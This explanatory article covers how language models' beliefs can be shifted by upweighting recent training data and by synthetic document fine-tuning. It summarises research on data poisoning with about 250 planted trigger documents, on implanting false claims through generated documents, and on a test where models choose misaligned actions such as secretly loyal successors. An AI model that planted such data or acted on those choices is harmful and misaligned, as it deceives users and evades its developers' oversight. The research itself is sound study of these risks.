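# Shifting a language model's beliefs with upweighted and targeted training data

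## How training data gives a model its beliefs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, which is the source of almost everything it can state about the world. The collection ends at some date, so the model's answers become outdated. Developers who want newer answers can give newer text a larger share of the training data, or they can train the finished model further on documents about the new facts. Both methods use the same training process that produced the old answers.

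A language model whose training text ends in spring 2026 will most likely answer "Starmer" when asked who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026, the date on the government's transcript of *Andy Burnham's first speech as Prime Minister* (2026). He still held the office when LBC published *Backbencher urges PM to ‘move from words to action’*, which describes him as five months into the job. Burnham is also the seventh prime minister in a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026), so the web is full of pages that name David Cameron, Theresa May, Boris Johnson, Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak or Starmer as the current prime minister.

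Commercial assistants made mistakes of this kind in 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in May and June, for the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The German broadcaster DW found Olaf Scholz named as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. RNZ (2025) reported that three of the assistants answered "Francis" when asked who the Pope was, although Leo XIV had already succeeded him. The journalists asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own pages where possible, so some of these errors may come from old web pages rather than old training data.

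### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. Training lowers the next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

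Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens of the training text and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a document reads "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Andy Burnham" and, for simplicity, treat the name as one token. If the model gave that name a probability of 0.001, the name adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The training program calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. This makes Burnham's name slightly more probable after those words and the other names, taken together, slightly less probable.

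The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, whether or not the text is true. Suppose the same opening words occur many times in the data, followed by "Burnham" a fraction $q$ of the time and by "Starmer" the rest. If the model gives "Burnham" probability $p$, its average loss at that position is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p=q$. If "Burnham" follows once for every 99 times "Starmer" does, the loss is lowest when the model gives "Burnham" 1%. Users see a more lopsided split, because a model set to output its most probable token will answer "Starmer" every time.

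Real training is more complicated than this sum. A model uses the same weights in every context, so an article about Burnham's cabinet can also change its answer, and the model can learn to give a different name when the text includes the words "in August 2026".

### The stages of training and the knowledge cutoff

Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text. This produces a base model, which only continues text and may well follow a question with another question. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained models from scratch on Polish writing from before 1918, notes that its own base model only continues text.

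Many developers then add midtraining, which is more training of the same kind on a smaller mixture of data that they choose. In "Model Spec Midtraining", a May 2026 example listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers first teach a model the contents of the document that sets out how it should behave, then give it the training meant to produce that behaviour. After midtraining, developers turn the model into an assistant using example conversations and feedback on its answers.

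Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller, chosen dataset. The dataset can consist of conversations or plain documents, and training on documents uses the same next-token loss as pretraining.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

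$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With the rank $r$ set to 64, $B$ is 8,192 by 64 and $A$ is 64 by 8,192, so there are about one million numbers to train. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) mostly used a rank of 64 and an $\alpha$ of 128 to change the beliefs of models with public weights.

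A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) uses the cutoff to define when a stored fact is out of date. It treats a fact such as "head of government of the United Kingdom" as a function of time, with one correct holder for each interval. The fact has drifted, for a given model, if the correct holder at the model's cutoff differs from the correct holder now. For a model with a cutoff of 1 May 2026, the correct holder was Starmer at the cutoff and is Burnham now, so the fact has drifted. The fact has not drifted for a model with a cutoff of 1 October, though that model may still get it wrong.

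In practice the cutoff is imprecise. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating it, found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly because the separate training stages used data of different ages. Models' statements about their own cutoffs are also unreliable. Some models give a date that is too early and then produce made-up events from long after their training ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) includes an anecdote about Nano Banana, Google's image model, which has a documented cutoff of June 2025. When it was asked about the events of December 2024, its answer described that date as being in the future.

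### What counts as a belief

Whether language models have beliefs in the way people do is an open question, but research on changing those beliefs doesn't depend on the answer. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with that claim, and they say it is uncertain whether models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. Their definition assumes nothing about experience. Because it requires consistency, one correct answer is weak evidence that a model believes a claim.

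After some training on Burnham's appointment, a model might complete the sentence "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" correctly but not change in any other way.

A broader change would show up when users reworded the question, asked it in Polish, or gave the model another role to play. The role can determine the result. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. The model then acted as if the claim were true only when its instructions introduced it as Qwen3. A tester who used only that prompt would not have seen that the apparent belief depended on the role.

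The new fact may also affect the model's reasoning about something else. A model asked how many people have become British prime minister since the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union should answer six if it counts Burnham and five if it doesn't, though the question mentions neither him nor Starmer. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of use. The researchers trained a model on the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, then asked it to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run. Outdated facts can do harm in the same way, and the user may never see the outdated premise behind an answer. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of a model that relies on superseded medical knowledge when it makes a health recommendation.

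An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a model can reason from a claim without affirming it. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when in fact it weakens with the square. The model used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but when given descriptions of both laws and asked to reason about which was more likely, it picked the square law. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure what they call belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge in use, under challenge and in the network's internal activity.

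### Why new information starts at a disadvantage

If a model's training data ends before 20 July 2026, it contains no evidence that Burnham is prime minister. If the data ends in October, it contains some, but there is far more text from Starmer's two years in office than from Burnham's three months, and for years most articles about Burnham described him as mayor of Greater Manchester. Training on next-token loss makes the model assign higher probability to the more frequent continuation. Slocum and colleagues cite two earlier studies of conflicting training data. In one, which claim the models adopted depended on how often each appeared, and in the other, the models tended to adopt claims from sources that looked trustworthy.

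Old text also usually lacks dates where they would help. "The prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer, said yesterday" was correct on the day of publication, but the sentence stays unchanged in the data after it stops being correct. In Elbadry and colleagues' terms, the fact is a function of time, and the sentence omits the time. Some researchers add this missing information. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites 2022 work by Dhingra and colleagues that ties facts to explicit dates so that users can query them by date. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) train separate sub-models on two-year slices of text, then switch off every sub-model whose slice ends after the date of the question. Ordinary web text is not sorted by date in this way.

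An example from Elbadry and colleagues suggests that older text can strongly influence a model's answers. They asked six models 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. A chat version of Llama 2 with a cutoff of September 2022 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, as expected, since Wolf held the office at the cutoff. But when asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel. He had left in December 2020, well before the cutoff, and the club had changed coach more than once by then. This is only one answer, but it fits the account in which models favor information that appears often in their training data over information that is more recent.

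The models' output showed no sign of doubt about outdated answers. Methods that look for uncertainty in the output could hardly distinguish outdated facts from current ones, scoring 0.49 to 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations scored 0.83 to 0.95. The activations therefore contain some information about which facts are outdated, but in normal use it does not affect the answer enough to correct it.

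*Wieszcz-XIX* cites a 2021 finding by Lazaridou and colleagues that models do worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger does not fix this by itself. A year later, Luu and colleagues found across eight tasks that continued pretraining recovered only part of the lost performance. Both results concern models that are now old, but the reason behind them still holds, since a larger network trained on the same text has only that text to learn from.

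### Ways of changing the answer

One way to shift a model's beliefs is to raise the share of recent text in its pretraining or midtraining data above the natural level, by repeating that text, sampling it more often or adding more of it. This affects the model's beliefs about many facts at once, including ones that nobody thought to list, but only someone running large-scale training can do it.

The other route, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), starts with a finished model and a particular claim. Another language model writes thousands of varied documents that all treat the claim as true, and the developer fine-tunes the finished model on them as if they were more pretraining text. For the claim about Burnham, the documents might be news reports, encyclopedia entries, meeting minutes and letters to Downing Street.

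Three alternatives avoid further training on documents. A developer can put the fact in the prompt, but must do so in every conversation. With retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's context when a question is asked. This fails when the documents are out of date, a problem that *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines. Direct weight editing makes a small, calculated change to selected weights to replace one association with another, such as changing the prime minister of the United Kingdom from Starmer to Burnham. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, models gave up facts supplied in prompts when challenged, and mostly failed to apply edited facts in related tasks.

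### Why researchers test with false facts

Much of the evidence about targeted fine-tuning comes from experiments that teach models false claims, because it is easier to tell that the fine-tuning caused the change. If a model names Burnham after fine-tuning on documents about his appointment, it might have already learned this in pretraining, since cutoffs are blurred and the data could include a few pages from late July. But if a model that used to give 350°F for baking a cake starts giving 450°F, the new documents are the only plausible cause. For each false claim, Wang and colleagues write a detailed description of a world where it is true and another of the real world, then generate test questions from the pair.

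A model may already favour a false claim before it is fine-tuned on it. Slocum and colleagues picked newsworthy events from after the training cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and used false versions in which the event had not happened. Because the real events were surprising, the model often favoured the false version before any fine-tuning. Measuring how much the fine-tuning documents added therefore requires a comparison with the original model.

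The results also depend heavily on prior plausibility, or how likely the model finds a claim before training on it. Slocum and colleagues sort their false claims into invented events after the cutoff, invented events before it, subtle technical errors, and egregious errors like the cube law of gravity. Burnham's appointment falls between the first two groups because it happened after the cutoff, where Slocum and colleagues expect no contradicting data, but a lot of undated text contradicts it. It is also plausible, so we can probably infer little about it from the failures with gravity.

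Direct evidence on true claims is more limited. Wang and colleagues collected real articles about events after a model's cutoff, and compared training on those with training on synthetic documents about the same events. They matched the two sets by number of tokens, because the real articles were about twice as long. Both sets taught the model about equally well. This supports using synthetic documents for real news, but because the study compared only kinds of document, it doesn't show whether a model learns a true claim more easily than an equally plausible false one. Presumably it does, since a true claim agrees with whatever else the model has learned about the same events, and later text will tend to confirm it.

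True updates also have to preserve the old fact as history, which these experiments mostly do not test. When researchers implant a false baking temperature, they count it as a success if the old answer disappears. But a model that learns of a new prime minister must still know that Starmer held the office, because a user may ask who was prime minister in 2025.

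## Raising the share of new data in a large training run

Developers assemble pretraining data from sources such as web crawls, code, academic papers and encyclopedias, and decide how much of the run each source makes up. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large language model, describes two mixtures. Web-crawl text, filtered or synthetic, makes up about 49% of the first and about 38% of the second, which replaces the first after roughly 15 trillion tokens, three quarters of the way through pretraining. A developer who wants a model to know that Andy Burnham is prime minister can adjust these proportions so that text from after July 2026 makes up a larger share of the run than it does of the web.

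### How a larger share changes the loss

Suppose the training data comes from several sources, and source $i$ has mixture share $w_i$, the fraction of training tokens that come from it. The shares add up to 1. The next-token loss over the whole mixture is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss on tokens from source $i$. Doubling a source's share doubles its term in the sum, so on average its documents have twice the influence on each adjustment of the model. The other shares have to shrink to make room. Repeating the documents, sampling them more often and multiplying their loss by a constant all change the balance of the sum in the same way.

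Now suppose that 1,000 documents name Starmer as prime minister and 10 name Burnham, once each, in contexts that the model cannot tell apart. The loss-minimizing model matches these frequencies and gives "Burnham" 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the developer counts each of the ten documents $c$ times, the probability becomes

$$p=\frac{10c}{10c+1000}$$

The probability of "Burnham" is 50% with $c=100$, 90% with $c=900$, and 99% with $c=9{,}900$. The probability rises smoothly, but a model set to output its most probable token switches from "Starmer" to "Burnham" as soon as $c$ passes 100.

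The added text can still be a tiny part of the run. Ten documents of 1,000 tokens each, counted 900 times, come to 9 million tokens, which is less than 0.001% of a trillion-token run. In this example, only the ratio of new to old answers to the same question matters.

Real models come fairly close to this kind of frequency matching when the competing answers are consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one systematic rule, the correct solution got 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability. It fell short of half mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. In a similar experiment, models of up to 3 billion parameters also split almost evenly. When the errors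 were random, the correct solution got 59% in a model of 86 million parameters, so the errors got a little less than their share of the data. When Krestnikov raised the systematic error to 60% and then 80% of the data, the models favored it in 72% and then 90% of comparisons.

One of Krestnikov's systematic rules lost some probability to the correct answer, for reasons that remain unclear, but the other results suggest that a new answer gets no advantage from being true. Pages that name Starmer agree with one another, as the systematic errors did, so pages that name Burnham probably have to outnumber them or carry some cue that distinguishes them from the old pages.

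### How dates let a model keep both answers

If a model cannot distinguish old contexts from new ones and gives "Burnham" a probability of 90%, it will do so for 2025 too. Dates in the text can prevent this. If the older documents mention 2025 and the newer ones mention autumn 2026, the loss is lowest when the model gives nearly all the probability to "Starmer" after a mention of 2025 and to "Burnham" after a mention of autumn 2026, whatever the ratio of older to newer documents.

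Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, work out how much a date cue is worth. They describe a fact by its identity $I$ (here, the office of prime minister), a year $Y$ and a value $V$ (the name). They then compare the lowest loss that a model can reach without using the year and with it:

$$\min_{r}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log r(V\mid I)]\;-\;\min_{p}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log p(V\mid I,Y)]=\mathrm{MI}(V;Y\mid I)$$

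The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the year reveals about the name for a given office. If the date always determines the name, in the prime minister example it lowers the loss per mention by about 0.06 when 1% of the documents name Burnham, 0.69 when half do, and 0.33 when 90% do. This suggests that moderate upweighting gives a model a stronger incentive to learn from dates than no upweighting or a very large factor.

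Zhao and Zhu tested the role of dates using records of 25,000 invented people whose jobs and cities changed between 2000 and 2024. When they shuffled the records and began each one with its year, the models could answer for every year tested, even during the first pass through the data. When they presented each person's records in chronological order, the models knew the most recent period but did poorly on the others. Neighboring records of the same person nearly always agreed, so the year barely helped the model predict them. However, the chronological models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a later change.

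Combining the two arrangements worked best. A model trained on shuffled records of earlier years and ordered records of recent ones was the only one with high accuracy on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present, the kind users usually ask. The researchers also further trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model that had already finished its training, on data arranged this way. Its accuracy on undated questions about the present rose from 42% to 98%. Some of that gain must come from seeing the records at all, since the 42% was measured before the extra training.

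Models trained on ordinary text also use dates. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that respond to phrases such as "In 2004". Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Disabling these particular heads made the models worse at recalling facts about particular years but left their other knowledge intact.

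A cruder option is to leave out the older text. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), models pretrained only on a recent window often predicted the following year's text better than models pretrained on all the years. This held for general web text and biomedical text, but neither approach was better for scientific preprints. However, a model trained only on recent text has less to learn from about who held an office in earlier years.

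### Share, run length and repetition

New text is scarce by definition, so a larger share soon means repeating it. If a run has $D_{\text{total}}$ tokens, a share $h$ goes to the new text, and there are $D_{\text{target}}$ distinct tokens of it, then the number of passes over the new text is

$$r=\frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

The training run for *UltraBERT* (2026), a model that fills in missing words, made 2.8 passes through 20.9 billion distinct tokens of mathematical text. This came to 58.4 billion tokens, or 2.9% of the 2-trillion-token run. A developer with only 1 billion tokens of text from after July 2026 would need 20 passes for that text to make up 1% of a run that long, and 100 passes for 5%.

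A scarce dataset can be repeated more times when it is mixed with fresh text. Earlier work on training with a single repeated dataset found that about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs in which only the scarce source was repeated and the general text was always fresh. In these mixtures, the best number of passes rose to 15 or 20. Beyond the best point, the model began to overfit, and its loss on unseen text from the scarce source levelled off and then rose. The number of passes determined when this began, so the same share of the mixture could be safe for a large dataset and harmful for a small one. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one of 539 million. Both shares come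 to about 20 passes because the larger model was trained for longer.

Sedova and colleagues describe the falling value of repetition with a formula for effective data:

$$D_T=D_{\text{target}}\left(1+r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right)$$

The constant $r_1$ comes from fitting the formula to training runs. The first few passes each count almost as much as new text. After many passes, the total levels off at $(1+r_1)$ times the size of the dataset.

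Their experiments also suggest that collecting more text works better than repeating the best of it. They ranked web documents by quality and upweighted only the top slice. After 30 billion training tokens, using roughly the best tenth gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the best hundredth, which the model had seen many more times. This is a reason to include regional papers and trade magazines in a news update, along with a few excellent sources. However, the models had at most 805 million parameters, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text rather than which facts they could recall.

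A developer can also continue pretraining on recent text alone. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) does this with six open-weight models, using only web crawls made after each model's cutoff. However, a crawl's date only loosely indicates how recent its contents are. A page collected in 2025 may have been online since 2015, so a training set made entirely of new crawls still contains a lot of old information.

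### Thresholds in share and model size

The example with Starmer and Burnham assumes that a model has enough capacity to match every frequency in its data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied what happens when capacity is limited. They created biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, they shuffled its five sentences and picked the wording of each from five templates. They mixed the biographies with educational web text and trained models from scratch on the mixture. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it produced exactly the right value.

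With 320,000 biographies, a model of 70 million parameters and a run of 32 billion tokens, accuracy depended on the biographies' share as follows (averages of three runs):

| Share of biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores 0.44%, so the model learned essentially nothing from biographies that made up a fifth of its training data. A model of 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had a sharper threshold. It was still at chance when biographies made up 30% of its training data, but reached about 80% accuracy at 40%. When the researchers fixed the share and varied model size, accuracy also stayed near zero up to a certain size and then climbed quickly above 60%. A larger share lowered that size. Models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters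 also had thresholds, in shorter runs with fewer biographies.

At a 20% share, much longer training did not help. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long, for about 3,000 exposures to each biography, and the 410-million-parameter model four times as long, for about 200. Both stayed near zero. At shares above 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training that the smaller model needed, so the number of exposures per biography stayed about the same. Below 40%, the training it needed grew at least exponentially as the share fell.

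Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for the space they use. Say the model can store $M$ bits of information, the biographies have share $r$, and each fact accounts for a fraction $p$ of the biography data. Spending one bit on a fact lowers the total loss by $rp$. The alternative is to spend that bit on web text, where the loss falls with capacity along a power law, $C+A M^{-\alpha}$, so that one more bit lowers the total loss by $(1-r)\,\alpha A/M^{\alpha+1}$. Facts are worth storing only if

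$$rp>\frac{(1-r)\,\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

All the biographical facts are equally frequent, so they cross this threshold together. Below it, the model does best by using all its capacity to predict web text, so it stores no biographies even if it has room for all of them. The inequality does not depend on the length of the run, so training the model longer on the same mixture does not make it store them.

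When $r$ is small, the inequality implies that the minimum frequency needed for a model to learn a fact falls with model size as $1/M^{\alpha+1}$. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and measured 1.152 directly. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They found a similar relationship in three families of public models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often facts appear in training data. Small trial runs are therefore a poor guide to what a larger model will learn. A developer who tries an extra 1% of recent news on a small model may see no benefit and drop the idea, even though the full-sized model would have learned from it.

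The threshold would be harder to see in ordinary data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the more often a fact appears in the pretraining data, the more likely the model is to recall it, with no sudden jump. This is compatible with a threshold, because real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, and averaging many separate thresholds produces a gradual increase. A change of prime minister gets so much coverage that it is probably well above the threshold for any large model, but the new junior ministers, with a handful of articles each, are more likely to fall below it.

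### Getting rare facts over the threshold

Raising the whole dataset's share of the training mix can reduce a model's general performance. With the 410-million-parameter model, a 30% share lowered average accuracy on five general tests by 2.1 percentage points compared with training on web text alone, and the model still learned none of the biographies. Gu and colleagues propose two ways to make each fact appear more often without changing the dataset's share.

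One option is to discard some of the facts. At a 20% share, the model trained on all 1.28 million biographies scored 0.4%. With a random quarter of them it scored 23.5%, with half 37.5%, and with 56% of them 39.8%. Keeping 62.5% left too few exposures per biography, and accuracy fell to 1.2%. The three successful runs lost about one point on the general tests. A developer updating a model on the news might therefore do better to include the 100,000 most important facts than a million facts at the same total share.

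The other remedy is to restate facts compactly. The researchers collected the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each, and made them 10% of the data in further training of an existing 410-million-parameter model. They then added short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, keeping the combined share at 10%. When the short entries came to 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many. General ability fell by nearly the same amount in both cases, about 1.6 points without the short entries and 1.8 with them.

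The compact entries worked for true facts about these real people. But nothing else in the data contradicted those facts, and a birth date never changes. When a new fact has replaced an older one, a developer also has to overcome the old answer.

### Why a fixed number of documents is sometimes enough

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data, seems to contradict these results. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of planted documents, all of which taught the same narrow response to an artificial trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough to teach the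 response at every model size, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Changing the amount of ordinary data while keeping the model the same size also made little difference.

The conflict mostly disappears when single facts are compared instead of whole datasets. In Gu and colleagues' failed run with the 410-million-parameter model, biographies made up 20% of the tokens, but there were 1.28 million of them, so each had about 0.000016%. The planted documents all taught one association. That association had about ten times the share of a single biography even in the largest model, and more than 200 times in the 600-million-parameter model. It was also simple to store, while the biographies contained 6.4 million separate values.

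This suggests that a model needs both a minimum frequency, which makes a fact worth storing, and a minimum number of exposures, which gives the model time to store it. Gu and colleagues' data fit this account. Above a 40% share, their small model needed about the same number of exposures whatever the share, as in the poisoning experiments. Extra exposures stopped helping only below that share. The effect of model size also fits. From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the share of the 250 documents fell by a factor of 22, while the measured exponent implies that the necessary frequency falls by a factor of about 35. No one appears to have tested the two conditions together, so this remains an inference.

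In both experiments, the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the data, so every document containing it supported the same response and there was no old answer to displace. In the formula for $p$ above, the number of competing documents would be zero instead of 1,000. A fixed number of documents may also be enough for a newly founded company. For a new prime minister, the number of pages naming the previous one grows with the corpus, so the number naming the new one has to grow too.

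### Upweighting documents about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of upweighting on a broad set of beliefs, in this case what models expect of AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they asked whether a model that reads many accounts of AI systems behaving badly will behave badly when it takes the role of an AI. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they added synthetic news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act as their developers intend. The documents often explained why the AI rejected the alternative. They made up about 1% of the training tokens, with 5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

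The test consisted of 4,174 questions that asked the model to choose between two actions as an AI in a given situation. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers had generated thousands of training documents around each of 2,671 questions and held back the other 1,503, which came from different source texts.

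| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the held-back questions shows that the model had learned more than the particular scenarios in its documents. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing text about AI. The filter for text about AI, which also caught text about menacing fictional machines, flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, much more than the 1% of new documents. But few web pages describe an AI facing these specific choices, so the new documents were probably the majority of the text that resembled the questions. If so, the result is what we would expect from the ratio of new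 to old answers.

The difference between the models remained after they were trained as assistants. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same assistant training, on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary web text. Without the instruction, the figures were 13% and 35%.

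After the same assistant training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 21% of the time with the instruction, less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in later training. When they added these documents only near the end of base training, the rate after assistant training was 42% to 43%. The timing of the documents can therefore change the size of upweighting's effect, and even its direction.

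Timing also affected how many aligned documents the model needed. In another version, Tice and colleagues left them out until a final stage of 1 billion tokens, split evenly between these synthetic documents and repeated midtraining data. The synthetic documents made up about 0.1% of the whole run, less than a tenth of the amount used when they were included throughout. The base model chose the misaligned action 0.9% of the time. After assistant training, its rate with the instruction was 9%, the same as for the model that had seen aligned documents throughout. Without the instruction, its rate was 15%. Concentrating new text at the end looks like a good option for a developer who has little of it.

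All of these figures come from two-option multiple-choice questions, and the documents closely matched the situations in those questions. Fiction with virtuous AI characters in other settings had a much smaller effect. The researchers trained each version only once. Changing a model's beliefs about AI behavior also differs from updating it on news, because no date separates the old claims from the new ones, and the model did not have to remember the old answer as something that used to be true.

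General ability fell somewhat. Across seven tests of the finished assistants, the average was 49% for the model trained on ordinary web text, 45% for the one with aligned documents throughout, and 47% for the one with aligned documents only at the end. Tice and colleagues call this decrease minimal, but some scores fell much further. With aligned documents throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical tasks, while instruction-following did not change. Those two drops may be partly due to chance, because the science and physical-task scores showed no such drops when the researchers added the same kind of documents to the filtered data. In that case, the score on grade-school maths fell from 35% to 24%.

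## Writing documents for a targeted fine-tune

A developer who cannot rerun pretraining can still fine-tune the finished model, but there may be very little text to train on. The news about one junior minister, for example, may amount to only a few articles. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes additional documents for training. Slocum and colleagues published a detailed version of the procedure in October 2025, along with experiments that changed one feature of the documents at a time. In most of these experiments, they implanted a single false claim in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

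### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The procedure starts with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It gives the background to the claim, the evidence for it and some of its consequences. The claim alone would leave too many details undecided. For example, if gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the length of a year on Earth might change, or something might keep it the same. Unless the universe context specifies which, the model writing the documents could give different answers in different documents.

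One of the false claims was that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios derived from the Fibonacci sequence. Its universe context supports the claim with made-up details: a researcher who discovered the effect in 2018, an Oxford institute's analysis of 14 million trades, a brain-imaging study at Stanford, and a hedge fund's gain in forecasting accuracy. When a user asked the trained model to fix a trading program, it cited the researcher and the Oxford institute, so it had learned the supporting details along with the main claim.

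A language model then turns the context into documents in stages. It lists document types, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters, proposes ideas for specific documents of each type, and then writes the documents in full. Some versions of the pipeline first split the context into key facts and run these stages for each fact. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which used synthetic documents to train a particular behavior into a model, reports a run with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type, and a random number of documents per idea, from 1 to 10. That makes 33,000 ideas, and about 180,000 documents if the number per idea averages 5.5.

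Next, a model critiques and revises every document. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, one round of revision strengthened the implanted belief, and a second left it the same or slightly weaker.

The researchers then put a short marker tag at the start of each synthetic document and add ordinary web pages to the training data. Both steps make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated answers. They mask the tag, leaving it out of the next-token loss, but the model can still use it to predict the text that follows. Finally, they fine-tune the model with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

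The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them come to about 20 million tokens. Writing them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Documents about 100 new ministers would therefore cost $8,000 with Haiku or $1,600 with Nano. Later projects have used longer documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a run with about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, or about 3,600 tokens per document. Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the universe context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the document types, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the documents.

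The same procedure works for true claims, and Slocum and colleagues used it to implant 20 of them in one experiment. For the claim about Burnham, the universe context would be a summary of real reporting. The writing model needs this summary because it has a knowledge cutoff too. If its own data ends in spring 2026, it will tend to write that Starmer is prime minister wherever the context doesn't say otherwise. The summary should also cover Starmer's time in office, and the documents should carry dates, so that the fine-tuned model can learn who was prime minister at each time.

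### Consistency and direct statement

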